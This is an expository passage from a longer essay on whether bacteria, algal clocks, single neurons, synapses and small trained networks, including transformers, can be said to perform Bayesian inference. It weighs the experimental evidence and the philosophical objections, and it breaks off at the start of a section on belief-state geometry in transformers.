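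There is also disagreement about what receptor activity represents. Mattingly and colleagues warn that CheA activity is not necessarily the cell's estimate of anything. They argue that the information is in how the activity changes over time, and that later steps in the pathway decode it. An optimal posterior already includes all the relevant information from past evidence. If the recent history of the activity contains more information about the cell's direction than its current level does, then the current level is not the best posterior available to the cell.

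The filter model has some further support. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) found that a filtering model whose only adjustable number describes the noise reproduces how sensory information increases as weak gradients get steeper. In steep gradients the information reaches about 0.4 bits, while knowing for certain which of two equally likely directions is right would take 1 bit.

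Researchers disagree about how much the lost information slows the cell. In Mattingly and colleagues' theory, climbing speed grows with the square root of the information, so a cell with 1% of the information climbs at 10% of the ideal speed. Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that runs and tumbles are a good strategy for a cell with noisy sensors. Noise lengthens some runs and shortens others, and in shallow gradients these effects cancel out on average. A slime mould cell, which is larger, compares concentrations across its body and picks a direction, so its errors send it the wrong way.

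If Endres is right, a bacterium can be good at finding food without being good at inference. Its success is then weak evidence that it contains an accurate Bayesian filter, and stronger evidence would have to come from measurements of its chemistry, such as the methylation curve.

### A clock in a blue-green alga

The street-lamp timer from the previous section predicts when the sun will set but never corrects itself. *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled cyanobacterium (blue-green alga), has a clock that both predicts sunset and corrects itself. In *Reductio ad bacterium*, the philosopher Sheredos (2012) used this clock to test a theory of the mind.

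The theory comes from the philosopher Andy Clark, who proposed that brains work by constantly predicting their own inputs. Predictions flow one way through a hierarchy, and prediction errors flow the other way to correct them. Sheredos argues that the alga's clock meets Clark's criteria.

The clock's main component is a protein called KaiC, which gains and loses phosphate groups at two sites over about 24 hours. In the morning it has none. A second protein, KaiA, helps it gain one by dusk and another early in the night. Late in the night it loses the first group, and a third protein, KaiB, then stops KaiA from helping. KaiC loses its remaining group by morning. The cycle continues even in constant light, so the state of KaiC at any moment serves as a prediction of the time of day.

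The cell acts on this prediction by switching on a gene for photosynthesis during the predicted day, with a peak before the predicted evening. If the sun is up, photosynthesis produces ATP, a molecule that supplies the phosphate groups KaiC needs for the next part of its cycle. If the prediction was wrong, the supply falls short and the clock shifts.

The size and direction of the shift depend on the time that the clock predicts. Researchers imitated a shortage by adding a pulse of ADP, the molecule left over when ATP gives up a phosphate group. The pulse moved the clock forwards or backwards depending on when they added it, and had almost no effect during one part of the cycle. Sheredos interprets the shift as a correction for prediction error, because the effect of the same signal depends on what the clock predicted. The clock also influences its own input by controlling photosynthesis,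 which he counts as the two-way interaction that Clark's theory requires.

Sheredos draws separate conclusions about cognition and consciousness. If Clark is right about what cognition is, he argues, nearly every living thing has it, because nearly every living thing has a daily clock. Despite his title, he doesn't think this is absurd, since cognition might be continuous with life. But he thinks it should make cognitive scientists more careful about what they expect Clark's theory to achieve.

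Sheredos assumes that single-celled algae have no experiences. If so, meeting Clark's criteria can't be enough for consciousness. He grants that the theory might help us understand the experiences of a creature we have other reasons to think is conscious, but he denies that it comes close to explaining why the creature has them.

Someone who thinks predictive processing is sufficient for consciousness could deny that algae lack experiences. Sheredos calls the assumption that they lack them "eminently plausible" and doesn't argue for it. Most people would agree with him, but his argument gives no reason for someone who already believes that every living cell feels something to change their mind. It does establish that one can't accept all three of these claims: that the clock meets the criteria, that meeting them is enough for consciousness, and that algae are not conscious.

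Someone who finds it hard to accept that algae think could instead deny that the clock meets the criteria. Clark's theory concerns hierarchies of prediction, so one could require more levels than a clock and its inputs provide. One could also require the system to represent its own uncertainty. KaiC's state indicates a time, but Sheredos describes nothing that indicates how confident the alga is about it. The angle of the governor's arms has the same limitation.

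The clock does treat some evidence as unreliable. It has to adjust as the days get longer but should not lose time because of one cloudy afternoon. In *Biophysical clocks face a trade-off between internal and external noise resistance*, Pittayakanchit, Lu and colleagues (2018) found that clocks that run on their own are good at ignoring changes in light caused by the weather but vulnerable to noise inside the cell. When there is enough internal noise, a simpler "hourglass" clock that responds to light and dark works better. Bayesian filtering has a similar effect to this resistance to weather when a strong prediction outweighs one odd observation. But the clock could have the resistance built in, without tracking uncertainty from one day to the next.

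### What inference would be worth to a cell

A rock gains nothing from a Bayesian reading of its states, but a cell that could infer how its environment will change might grow faster, which would give the inference a function. *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* (Katz and Springer, 2016) simulated cells whose food alternates between the sugars glucose and galactose. Cells need time to prepare for a sugar, and in the simulation a cell that has prepared for the wrong one doesn't grow.

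In simple environments, inference often didn't help. Katz and Springer compared cells that always prepare for glucose, which usually allows faster growth, with cells that prepare for whichever sugar is more likely to come next. Suppose cells grow twice as fast on glucose, and there is a 60% chance that galactose comes next. Cells that prepare for galactose grow at an average rate of 0.6, while cells that prepare for glucose grow at 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. The cells that prepare for the more likely sugar have the probabilities right but do worse because they ignore how fast each sugar lets them grow.

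Inference was more useful when the pattern changed. In a second set of simulations, the environment switched between periods when the sugars alternated regularly and periods when there was only glucose. The cells couldn't observe which kind of period they were in, but they could infer it from the sequence of sugars. Cells that did so generally grew faster than cells that always chose glucose, chose at random or prepared for the last sugar they had encountered. In some conditions they grew nearly twice as fast.

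Based on the simulations, Katz and Springer also propose testing whether yeast and bacteria adapt faster the second time they meet a pattern. A cell that infers hidden periods should do so, while a cell that tracks only how often one sugar follows another should not. *Probabilistic Inference with Polymerizing Biochemical Circuits* (Katz and Fontana, 2022) cites *E. coli* that eventually kept up a steady growth rate when their food switched regularly between glucose and lactose. That shows memory, but a much simpler mechanism than Bayesian inference might produce it.

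Both papers also design chemical circuits that could carry out part of the inference. Katz and Springer's circuit has eight components and counts how often the sugar changes from glucose to galactose and the reverse. In Katz and Fontana's simulated circuit, molecules join into chains that record each change in the environment and leave behind different types of "memory molecules". Two of these types compete to attach to a third kind of molecule. If they attach equally easily and there are 80 of one type and 20 of the other, the first type will occupy about 80% of the available places.

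That competition does the division that an observer had to do for the tally counter. In the simulated cell, the fraction of occupied molecules approximates the posterior, and the cell can use it to control other reactions. Nobody has shown that natural cells contain either circuit.

Faster growth may explain why a cell would evolve to anticipate its food, but it doesn't show that the cell calculates probabilities. Natural selection favours cells that prepare for the right sugar at the right time. A cell that made the same choices by a simple rule of thumb would grow just as fast, and perhaps faster, since it wouldn't use energy building the counters.

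## A single neuron

A bacterium's receptors respond to the water around it, but most neurons receive signals only from other neurons, through junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires a spike, which is a brief electrical pulse, its synapses release chemicals that slightly raise or lower the voltage across the next neuron's membrane, called the membrane potential. Each change fades within tens of milliseconds, but if enough of them add up to push the voltage past a threshold, the receiving neuron fires a spike too.

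On the log odds scale, Bayes' rule is also addition, so several neuroscientists have proposed that a single neuron can do Bayesian inference. They disagree about which part of the cell does it.

### Deneve's neuron

*Bayesian inference in spiking neurons* (Deneve, 2004) proposed that a neuron tracks a hidden cause that is either on or off, such as rightward motion in one small part of the visual field. The cause switches on at rate r_on and off at rate r_off. Spikes reach synapse i at random, at rate q_on while the cause is on and q_off while it is off.

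Let L be the log odds that the cause is on, given all the spikes so far. Using natural logarithms, the best possible filter changes L as follows:

dL/dt = r_on (1 + e^−L) − r_off (1 + e^L) + Σ wᵢ sᵢ(t) − θ

Here sᵢ(t) stands for the spikes that reach synapse i. Each spike adds wᵢ, the logarithm of q_on / q_off for that synapse, to the log odds. If a synapse receives 20 spikes per second when the cause is on and 10 when it is off, each spike doubles the odds that the cause is on. The term θ, the sum of q_on − q_off over all the synapses, accounts for the evidence from silence. If that synapse stays silent for 100 milliseconds, the odds fall by a factor of about 2.7.

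The first two terms discount old evidence, because the cause may have switched since it came in. If both switching rates equal r, these terms become −r(e^L − e^−L), which is how Nakamura and Kobayashi's filter for a swimming bacterium forgets. When L is close to 0, e^L is about 1 + L and e^−L is about 1 − L, so the equation is approximately

dL/dt ≈ −2rL + new evidence

This describes a leaky integrator, a device that adds up its inputs while its total drains away. The time constant, the time the total takes to fall to 37% of its value, is 1/(2r). If the cause switches at 5 per second in each direction, the time constant is 100 milliseconds. Without further evidence, a neuron that had reached a probability of 60% would fall back to 53.7% in that time.

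The approximation makes Deneve's proposal plausible because the leaky integrator is also a standard simple model of a neuron's membrane. A neuron's voltage already adds up inputs and leaks, so the neuron would need no special machinery to do roughly the right calculation.

But it also makes the proposal easy to satisfy. A capacitor that loses charge through a resistor follows the same approximate equation, and so does a mug of tea that someone keeps reheating in short bursts. We could read either as tracking a hidden cause, since we could always find a switching rate to match its time constant. For example, a membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds fits a cause that switches at a rate of 50 per second in each direction.

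The full equation is harder to satisfy. Each synapse's effect must match how informative its spikes are, and the leak must match how often the actual cause switches. The leak must also speed up as L moves away from zero, toward certainty. At L = 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%, the exact forgetting term is more than three times as large as the leaky integrator's.

Deneve's neuron also has an unusual rule for firing. It fires only when L is higher than its earlier spikes indicate, so a high L alone isn't enough. A second quantity, G, is the log odds that an observer could work out from the neuron's output spikes alone. G leaks in the same way as L, but instead of being updated by the inputs, it jumps by a fixed amount, g, each time the neuron fires. The neuron fires when L exceeds G by more than g/2.

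Suppose g is 1, L and G both start at 0, and three input spikes arrive too quickly for the leak to matter. Each spike adds 0.69 to L. The first takes L to 0.69, so the neuron fires and G jumps to 1. The second takes L to 1.39, which is only 0.39 above G, so the neuron does not fire. The third takes L to 2.08, and the neuron fires again.

It is unclear which physical quantity corresponds to L. In Deneve's simplified version, the membrane potential corresponds to L − G plus a constant, so an electrode would measure how much the neuron had left to convey rather than how probable the cause was. The neuron would fire at the same times if the voltage instead corresponded to L and the firing threshold to G + g/2, which is possible because a real neuron's threshold does rise after it fires.

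Deneve's results come from mathematics and simulation. The simulated neuron fired irregularly, much as neurons in the brain do, although its inputs determined its spikes. Deneve also connected such neurons into a network, in which one neuron tracked whether a tiger was present and 100 others tracked signs of one, such as stripes or motion. The tiger neuron's estimate became much more certain than the stripes neuron's because it combined many weak cues. When Deneve added connections back from the tiger neuron, so that detecting a tiger would raise the estimated probability of stripes, activity grew uncontrollably because each neuron's spikes returned to it and were counted as new evidence. Adding inhibitory neurons that subtracted these returning signals solved the problem.

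### Recordings from real cells

Deneve (2008) returned to the model in *Bayesian spiking neurons I*. In *The tuning of tuning*, Zeldenrust, Calcini and colleagues (2024) compared it with real neurons. They recorded from 144 excitatory and 72 inhibitory cells in slices of the mouse brain area that processes touch from the whiskers. (Excitatory cells make the cells they connect to more likely to fire, and inhibitory cells make them less likely to.) They injected each cell with a current generated from 1,000 simulated neurons, whose firing depended on a hidden state that switched on and off. They then calculated how much of the information about the hidden state remained in the cell's spikes.

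As firing rates rose, the inhibitory cells levelled off at about 65% of the information in the current, compared with 64% for Deneve's model. Excitatory cells reached 51%, while the model reached 58% on the same input. Zeldenrust and colleagues conclude that only the inhibitory cells were close to optimal, though they suggest that excitatory cells may have a different function.

This is good evidence that some neurons pass on information efficiently, but weaker evidence that they calculate log odds. The researchers had already weighted each simulated spike by its log likelihood ratio before injecting the current, so the cell didn't have to compute each input's weight. They also found that an ordinary model neuron, which wasn't designed to follow Bayes' rule, reproduced the inhibitory cells' performance well when it included a mechanism that reduces firing during strong input.

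One simulation by Zeldenrust and colleagues does support a more specific part of Deneve's theory. When the hidden state switched slowly, the ordinary model neuron needed a weaker leak to do well, as expected from the time constant 1/(2r). They leave open how, and how quickly, a real neuron could adjust to a change in its input.

### Combining cues in dendrites

Neurons receive much of their input on branches called dendrites. In *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration*, Jordan, Sacramento and colleagues (2024) propose that these branches combine their inputs the way Bayes' rule combines several measurements of one thing.

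Suppose someone judges the tilt of a bar by sight and touch. Sight indicates 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and touch indicates 16 degrees with a variance of 2. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and all tilts were equally likely beforehand, the best estimate weights each cue by 1 divided by its variance:

(10 × 1 + 16 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 12 degrees

The variance of the combined estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67, which is lower than either cue's variance.

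People can come close to this standard. Colombo and Seriès describe a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, in which participants judged which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight, or by both. Ernst and Banks measured the variance of people's judgements with each sense alone and used the formula to predict the variance with both. The prediction was close to the variance they measured, including when they made the visual cue noisier.

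In the dendrite model, each branch pulls the voltage of the cell body towards a particular level. The strength of the pull depends on the branch's conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through its membrane. Suppose one branch pulls towards −60 millivolts with an effective conductance of 2 units, another pulls towards −54 millivolts with 1 unit, and all other currents are negligible.

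| | Two cues | Two branches |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 10 and 16 degrees | −60 and −54 millivolts |
| Weights | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 |
| Weighted average | 12 degrees | −58 millivolts |
| Effect of adding the second source on the variance | Falls from 1 to 0.67 | Falls by a third |

The variance in the right-hand column is the variance of the random fluctuations in the cell's voltage. In the model, these fluctuations shrink as the total conductance grows.

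Any circuit of this kind calculates a weighted average, as would two batteries connected through resistors. Jordan and colleagues derive the same equation for the voltage from the physics of the membrane and from Bayes' rule, so a recording that fits the equation supports both derivations equally.

This weakens Jordan and colleagues' comparisons with other groups' recordings. In mice, touching a whisker pulled a neuron's voltage towards roughly the same level wherever it had started. Jordan and colleagues interpret the starting voltage as a prior and the final level as the result of updating it. But physiologists would expect the same result from a rise in conductance, without using Bayes' rule. In macaques, some neurons fired less in response to a strong visual cue and a conflicting balance cue together than to the better of the two alone. A weighted average of the two cues explains this,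 whether or not the weights reflect the cues' reliability.

The Bayesian claim adds something if conductances come to match the reliability of the inputs. Jordan and colleagues derive a learning rule that would produce this match, and in simulations the rule gave more weight to less noisy inputs. They also trained a simulated network to judge by sight and touch whether a grating was tilted by more than 45 degrees, a task other researchers had given to rats. The network performed about as well as an ideal observer who knew exactly how noisy each cue was, and its pattern of errors resembled a rat's.

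Nobody has yet tested the learning rule directly. One proposed experiment would hold a neuron's voltage to a fluctuating target while stimulating its inputs. If the rule is right, the excitatory and inhibitory synapses should first change in opposite directions, until the average voltage matches the target. They should then change in the same direction, until the size of the fluctuations also matches. This would be a more informative test than the whisker recordings, because the physics of the membrane alone doesn't predict this sequence of changes.

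Even if the learning rule is right, the posterior in this model is a probability distribution over the cell's own voltage. It carries information about the tilt of a grating only because training made particular voltages correspond to particular tilts.

### Synapses that track uncertainty

In Aitchison, Jegminat and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic plasticity as Bayesian inference*, the unknown quantity is the best strength for a synapse. Most theories of learning give each synapse a single number, its current strength, and a rule for changing it after an error. Aitchison and colleagues propose that a synapse also keeps track of how uncertain that number is. An earlier version of the work, Aitchison, Pouget and Latham (2014), in *Probabilistic Synapses*, sets out the mathematics. The change in strength after an error is approximately

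(uncertainty of the synapse / noise in the error signal) × input × error

where the uncertainty and the noise are both variances. If one synapse has a variance of 0.1 and another has 0.4, the same error changes the second four times as much. There is also a slow drift back towards a prior, because the best strength may change over time. Uncertainty falls whenever an input spike arrives, since the synapse then gets information about whether its strength is right, and otherwise it gradually rises.

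Nobody can measure a synapse's uncertainty directly, so Aitchison and colleagues add a second hypothesis. The same synapse responds more strongly to some spikes than to others, and they propose that the variance of these responses equals the synapse's uncertainty. Together, the two hypotheses imply that a synapse's normalised variance (the variance divided by the average response) should be inversely proportional to the square root of its input's firing rate, so a synapse whose input fires four times as often should have half the normalised variance.

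They tested this with another group's data from mouse visual cortex. That group had estimated firing rates in living animals and then measured the responses of connected pairs of cells in brain slices. On logarithmic axes, the theory predicts a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.62, which differed significantly from zero but not from the prediction. In that version of the work, they did not test the more direct prediction that more variable synapses learn faster in living animals.

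However, *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* (2024), by Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues including Aitchison, gives another explanation for the same pattern. Reliable synapses use more energy, for example because they have to pump out more calcium after each spike. The researchers trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits while penalising them for reliability. The networks made their important synapses reliable and left the others noisy. Synapses with busier inputs ended up less variable, and less variable synapses learned more slowly, as in the Bayesian theory.

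They also proved a mathematical connection between saving energy in this way and approximate Bayesian inference. Evolution might therefore have arrived at Bayesian synapses by saving energy, or synapses might only look Bayesian because they are efficient. Malkin and colleagues think the answer depends on whether other parts of the brain use the information about uncertainty that the noise carries.

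Even if the noise does represent uncertainty, it might be uncertainty about something other than the synapse's best strength. Kappel and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Synapses learn to utilize stochastic pre-synaptic release*, suggest that it represents uncertainty about what the receiving neuron's cell body is doing. The same problem arose with the tally counter, where one state could express beliefs about different things.

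### Mechanism or performance

Anyone who proposes these models takes a position in an older dispute about whether Bayesian models describe how the brain works or only how well it performs. In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised Bayesian research that explained behaviour by analysing the task and paid little attention to psychological mechanisms. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that non-Bayesian models often fit the data equally well.

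Colombo and Seriès similarly point out that someone in the ridge experiment could give the same answers by looking them up in a table, or by using weights learned through trial and error, without representing any probabilities. They add that an answer is optimal only relative to a prior, a model of the noise and a penalty for each kind of mistake. Even so, they think we could learn that the brain is Bayesian if Bayesian models predicted both people's performance and features of neural mechanisms.

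Rescorla thinks we already have good reason to accept the most successful Bayesian models as approximately true. Physicists believe in subatomic particles because theories that include them explain so much, and he argues that we should treat the priors and posteriors in successful psychological models the same way. Critics complain that these models don't explain where the priors come from. Rescorla replies that Darwin couldn't explain heredity, which left his theory incomplete but still explanatory.

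The philosopher Ned Block objects that evolution can produce behaviour that fits Bayesian norms without any representation of probability. He cites an experiment in which researchers divided each pea plant's roots between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but the level was constant in one and varied in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. A sensible gambler would do the same, avoiding risk when the safe option is good enough and taking it when the safe option means starving. But pea plants have no nervous system, and Block thinks we can be fairly sure that they don't represent probabilities. Our perceptual systems might also fit Bayesian norms without representing probabilities.

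Rescorla agrees about the peas. He says the plants respond to how much the nutrients actually vary, and that nothing in the experiment gives us a reason to add degrees of belief to the explanation. He also doubts that a plant's physiology could do the necessary calculations.

That second reason doesn't distinguish peas from people as clearly as it seems to. If Jordan and colleagues are right, a membrane can combine cues optimally just by letting currents flow, and simple chemistry in a plant might also do more than we would expect. Rescorla's first reason is better. We should attribute a prior to a system when doing so explains something that a simpler account doesn't, such as how the system's responses change when the prior should change. Researchers could test this in neurons.

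### A test on one cell

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Optimizing Experimental Design to Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (Kuo and Walker, 2026) describes a test of this kind for groups of neurons in the early stages of vision. Researchers would train an animal in two situations where different stimuli are common, then show it the same stimulus in both. The responses should differ between the situations if the neurons encode a posterior, but not if they encode only the likelihood, in which case a later part of the brain would have to add the prior.

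The situations need to differ enough that their priors are clearly different, but not so much that the animal rarely sees the same stimulus in both. Kuo and Walker calculate which situations would best separate the two theories, and show that the usual experiments, which have only one situation, can't separate them. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had aimed to do so.

A version for one cell could use the kind of current that Zeldenrust and colleagues injected. The hidden cause would be on half the time in both of two sessions, but would switch in each direction at a rate of 10 per second in one and 25 per second in the other. The average current and the strength of each piece of evidence would stay the same. Occasionally, the researcher would add the same small pulse, too weak to make the cell fire, and measure how quickly its effect on the voltage fades. If the cell has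 learned the switching rates, Deneve's equation predicts a time constant of about 50 milliseconds in the first session and 20 in the second, as long as L is near 0. A cell with a fixed leak, or one that had adapted only to the average current, would recover equally quickly in both.

The realist would have a stronger case if the cell also leaked faster when the evidence was more one-sided. Deneve's simplified version predicts that the voltage leaks nearly four times as fast at L = 2, a probability of 88%, as at L = 0. A cell might happen to pass one of these tests because of some simple form of adaptation, but it would be harder to explain the right leak in both sessions and at several levels of certainty, particularly if the researchers had published the predicted values in advance.

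An instrumentalist could still reply that the cell has evolved a good rule for adjusting its leak and represents nothing. To answer that, researchers would need to change whatever carries L and see whether later processing responds as if the probability had changed. This is easier in an artificial network. If instead the leak never changed with the switching rate, the cell could still be a good filter for the conditions it evolved in, but we would have little reason to say it learns how quickly its surroundings change.

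### From the cell to the person

Suppose a person's neuron passed all these tests, and we agreed that it infers whether something is moving to the right. It wouldn't follow that the person had inferred anything, because a Bayesian description can be true of part of a person without being true of the whole person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism* notes that the system described may be an agent, a subsystem such as the perceptual system, or an artifact such as a robot.

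When people lift two objects of the same weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. Rescorla cites a model that explains this illusion as Bayesian inference about the objects' densities. The illusion persists even for someone who has just put both objects on a scale and knows they weigh the same. If the model is right, part of that person has concluded that the smaller object is heavier, which the person knows is false.

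The distinction between a person and their subsystems also matters when Bayesians defend their models. People often make mistakes on psychologists' questions about probability, and critics have taken this as evidence against Bayesian models of the mind. Rescorla replies that the models concern probabilities that people, or their subsystems, encode implicitly, and that someone can do badly on such questions and still make Bayesian inferences, just as someone can fail a logic class and still make deductive ones. This defence is reasonable, but if a subsystem can follow Bayes' rule while the person gets the answer wrong, then showing that the subsystem follows it can't establish that the person reasons well. *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational* quotes a textbook that compares the human mind to "a capable data scientist", which makes it easy to confuse the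 subsystem with the person.

Jordan and colleagues go further and describe each dendrite as having an opinion, with the cell body as a "decision maker" that weighs the opinions and settles on a compromise. This description helps explain a weighted average. But a person who believes that something is moving to the right can say so, doubt it, or step aside to avoid being hit. The neuron's L affects when one cell fires, and the person can do these things only because a great many other cells respond.

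## Small trained networks

Researchers can read and overwrite every number in a small artificial network, but they don't have that access to a neuron. If they also wrote the process that generates the training data, they can calculate the correct posterior at every step.

An artificial network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a computer adjusts the strengths over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network, so any posterior it contains comes from training.

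### Probes and the readout fallacy

Researchers use a probe to look for a posterior in a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity. Researchers run the network on thousands of inputs, record the activity of its units, and calculate the correct posterior for each input. They then train the probe to predict the posterior from the activity, and usually test it on inputs they held back. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum of the units' activity. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the posterior that the probe accounts for, so a perfect probe scores 1.

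A high probe score proves little, because the raw inputs also determine the posterior. If a network only copied its inputs from one layer to the next, a flexible enough probe could calculate the posterior from the copies, and the probe would have done all the inference. The recorder had the same problem, since it stored every result without using any of them. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the mistake of crediting the network with the probe's inference the readout fallacy.

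Even a cleverer test can give a false positive. In 2017 Orhan and Ma trained networks to combine two cues, froze them, and connected their hidden layers to larger networks that also received a third cue. The larger networks combined all three cues optimally, which they could do only if the hidden layer carried information about how reliable the first two were. Orhan and Ma concluded that ordinary training produces probabilistic representations. But as Kalburge and Lengyel point out, the larger networks could have performed just as well with a "copycat" hidden layer that passed the first two cues along unchanged.

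### Enough information, but no more

Kalburge and Lengyel therefore add a second condition. Activity that represents a posterior must be sufficient, which means that one can work out the posterior from it. It must also be minimal, which means that it carries no information about the inputs that the posterior doesn't need. Let X be the inputs, r the activity and p the posterior, and let I(a; b) be the information that a carries about b. The conditions are then

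I(r; p) = I(X; p), with I(X; r) as small as possible

In the earlier example of the tilted bar, sight indicated 10 degrees and touch 16, and the best estimate was 12. Readings of 8 and 20 degrees, with the same variances, give the same posterior. A minimal representation would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from it which pair of readings produced it. A copycat would contain 10 and 16 in one case and 8 and 20 in the other.

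Minimality also rules out some readings of the earlier counters. The tally counter passes if we read it as estimating an unknown bias, because each of its states corresponds to a different posterior. It fails if we read it as choosing between the 75% coin and the 25% coin, because (4, 2) and (3, 1) then give the same posterior. The difference counter passes on that reading, but it would also pass if the coins were 60% and 40%, so minimality doesn't leave only one possible reading.

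*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses a less demanding definition of a belief state, as any summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. The recorder's complete list of inputs meets this definition.

Kalburge and Lengyel distinguish a strong and a weak version of their condition. In a strong probabilistic representation, nothing downstream can recover the irrelevant information. In a weak one, that information is still there, but a linear readout can pick out the posterior and ignore the rest. They include the weak version because an animal that doesn't know its next task may do better to keep the details. However, they think a weak representation only makes the probabilistic computation easier for whatever comes next, and doesn't perform it.

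### Networks that failed the test

They tried the test on the kinds of network and task that Orhan and Ma had used. In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same quantity, which the network has to estimate. In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different quantity, and the network has to estimate the sum. In Kalman filtering, which is Bayesian filtering with bell-curve noise, the quantity drifts over 40 steps, and the network has to estimate its current value from noisy measurements. The reliability of the evidence varies from trial to trial and is not given to the network.

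For the first two tasks, the networks had one hidden layer of 200 units. For the third, Kalburge and Lengyel used a 13-unit recurrent network, which carries its activity forward from one step to the next. On each network, they trained a flexible probe and a linear probe to decode the posterior, and another flexible probe to reconstruct the inputs. If a network has a strong representation, the flexible probe for the posterior should succeed and the probe for the inputs should fail. For comparison, they also probed copycat networks and layers built by hand to encode only the posterior.

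The trained networks gave close to the best possible estimates, but none of them had a strong representation.

| Task | Could the flexible probe find the posterior? | Had the network discarded input information? | Could the linear probe find the posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Yes | No more than the copycat | Yes, but it could in the copycat too |
| Coordinate transformation | Yes | No more than the copycat | Partly, with no clear gain from training |
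| Kalman filtering | Less well than in the copycat | Some, but less than an ideal filter | Hardly |

In Kalman filtering, the networks got worse on both conditions as training went on, even though their estimates were good. Cutting the hidden layer to five units, too few to store all the relevant measurements, didn't produce a posterior either. In one version of cue combination, Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks only on weak signals and tested them on stronger ones. These networks had roughly the right average but the same uncertainty on every trial.

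These results show that a network can make nearly optimal estimates without a posterior in its hidden layer, but not that training never produces one. Kalburge and Lengyel trained every network to minimise the squared error of a single estimate, so a network could do as well as possible by outputting only the posterior mean. It had to give more weight to more reliable cues, but it didn't have to output any measure of uncertainty.

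It is also doubtful that failing the strong version matters much. A doctor who remembers both of a patient's test results can still have an opinion about whether the patient is ill. The medical spreadsheet fails if we test the whole sheet, since it keeps every test result, but passes if we test only the cell with the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel accept that the test applies to particular circuits and not to whole brains, since retinal cells keep details that the posterior doesn't need. But then the result depends on which circuit we test.

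The conclusion also depends on the probe, because a very flexible one might recover the inputs from traces too faint for the network itself to use. The researchers plan to study this. And the test needs a known posterior, which we don't have for ordinary photographs or conversations.

Finally, a layer could contain exactly the posterior and nothing else without affecting the network's outputs. To show that a network uses a posterior, researchers have to change it and check that the outputs change as Bayes' rule requires.

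### Bayesian wind tunnels

The other experiments here use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, such as words or symbols, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. At each position it has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones.

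Transformers are trained with a different penalty from the networks that failed. For each prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The predictions that minimize the average penalty are those of an ideal Bayesian who knows how the data are generated. Training therefore rewards the right uncertainty as well as the right guess, but it doesn't directly constrain how the network computes either.

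Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested how close small transformers come to this ideal. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct posterior is known and there are too many possible problems to memorise. In one task, each sequence has a new secret code that matches 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 others. After 15 matches, five symbols are left, and the correct prediction gives each a probability of 20%, which is an uncertainty of 2.32 bits. Over the whole sequence, the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.67 million parameters (adjustable numbers) differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits on average.

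The accuracy is impressive, but the inference is easy. Each match rules out some codes, so a network only has to exclude the symbols that have already appeared.

Another task requires real weighing of evidence. It uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol that depends on the state. Each sequence comes from a new process with five states, and begins with a description of that process. The best transformer's uncertainty was off by only 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. The error rose to 0.013 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50. An ordinary feedforward network of the same size, without attention, was off by about 0.4 bits at every length. (A second transformer, which the researchers used to compare different types of network, was off by 0.049 bits, so the smallest figure is not typical.)

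The longer sequences matter because a good fit at one length can be misleading. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a transformer without attention in its top two layers. It was off by 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but by 1.79 bits at 50 steps. Anyone who had tested it only at 20 steps would have thought it had learned Bayesian filtering.

Two networks can carry out nearly the same Bayesian inference by different mechanisms. Mamba, a design without attention, did better than the comparison transformer on the hidden Markov task, with an error of 0.024 bits. Success on one inference problem also doesn't guarantee success on another. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, did well on the secret codes but failed on the hidden Markov task.

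Agarwal and colleagues looked inside their networks. Removing any one layer from the secret-code transformer increased its error more than tenfold, and they could partly recover the posterior's uncertainty with linear probes. But removing a layer only shows that the layer was useful, and uncertainty is only a summary of the posterior. They didn't change a posterior inside the network or test whether the network had discarded its inputs. They describe their claim as being about the function from inputs to outputs, and the evidence for that claim is very strong.

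A follow-up study, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), found a clear limit. It used sequences generated from two kinds of rule. With 16 numbers, a rule either added the same amount to every number, wrapping round at the end, or replaced each number using an arbitrary code. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, two matched pairs that fit an adding rule make that kind 15 times as likely as an arbitrary code, and three make it 210 times as likely.

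Transformers came within 0.12 bits of the correct uncertainty when each token always stood for the same number. When the tokens' meanings changed in every sequence, with the new order given at the start, the error was 1.28 bits. Making the network 112 times larger didn't help. Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever tokens stand for the numbers, so the failure comes from the procedure the network learned. Changing the tokens' meanings did no harm when the special kind of rule swapped symbols in pairs, since a network can recognise a swap without arithmetic.

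### Beliefs laid out in space

The idea that a transformer might contain a map of possible beliefs comes from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on a hidden Markov process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. A belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state.

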